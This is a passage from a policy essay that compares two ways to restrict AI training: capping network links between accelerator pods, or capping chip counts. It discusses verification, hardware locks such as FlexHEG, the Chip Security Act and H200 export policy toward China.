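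Another reply is to let both sides inspect the locking mechanism. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding a secure mechanism to AI chips, with an open-source design that anyone could audit and rules that countries would set together. This would protect a buyer from a rule that only the US government wanted. But an open design does not prove that the factory followed it. Scher and Thiergart raise the same problem for data centres that rival governments would both have to trust, because any company in the supply chain could have added a hidden weakness.

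Limiting speed in the network avoids much of this problem, because it doesn't change the chip and both governments can examine the switches. It does require the owner to admit foreign inspectors. That may be acceptable under a treaty that applies equally to both sides, but a private customer has little reason to agree.

American politics may also favour simpler measures. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, is meant to stop smuggling, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft does not require a kill switch and would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process. A compulsory limit on links would go well beyond that bill.

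### Is it better to limit links or chips?

A limit on links preserves far more of the chips' ordinary usefulness than a limit on their number. To slow the Llama run 100-fold by limiting the number of chips alone, a government would have to allow only 164 accelerators instead of 16,384, and the owner would also lose 99% of its capacity to run models. With pods, the owner could keep all 16,384 and run most text models nearly as well as before.

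However, chips are easier to count than data, and a limit on their number works whatever training method the owner uses. It also restricts synthetic text generation and other work that isolated pods could do. Its main weakness is smuggling, which would also weaken a limit on links, because chips that inspectors don't know about could be linked at any speed.

For sales to China, the two limits could work together. The 2026 policy on the H200 already restricts quantity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists networking across large clusters among the H200's advantages over Chinese accelerators, and selling the chip only in fixed sets would remove that advantage. But this restriction would need a hardware lock, because American inspectors are unlikely to get regular access to Chinese data centres.

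The United States and China already own large numbers of accelerators, so a limit on new chips would do little to restrain either for years. Pods could restrict the existing stock as soon as inspectors and equipment were in place. But a government could leave the agreement, reconnect its pods and have a full-size training cluster again within weeks. A country that had given up its chips, or never bought them, would need much longer to catch up.
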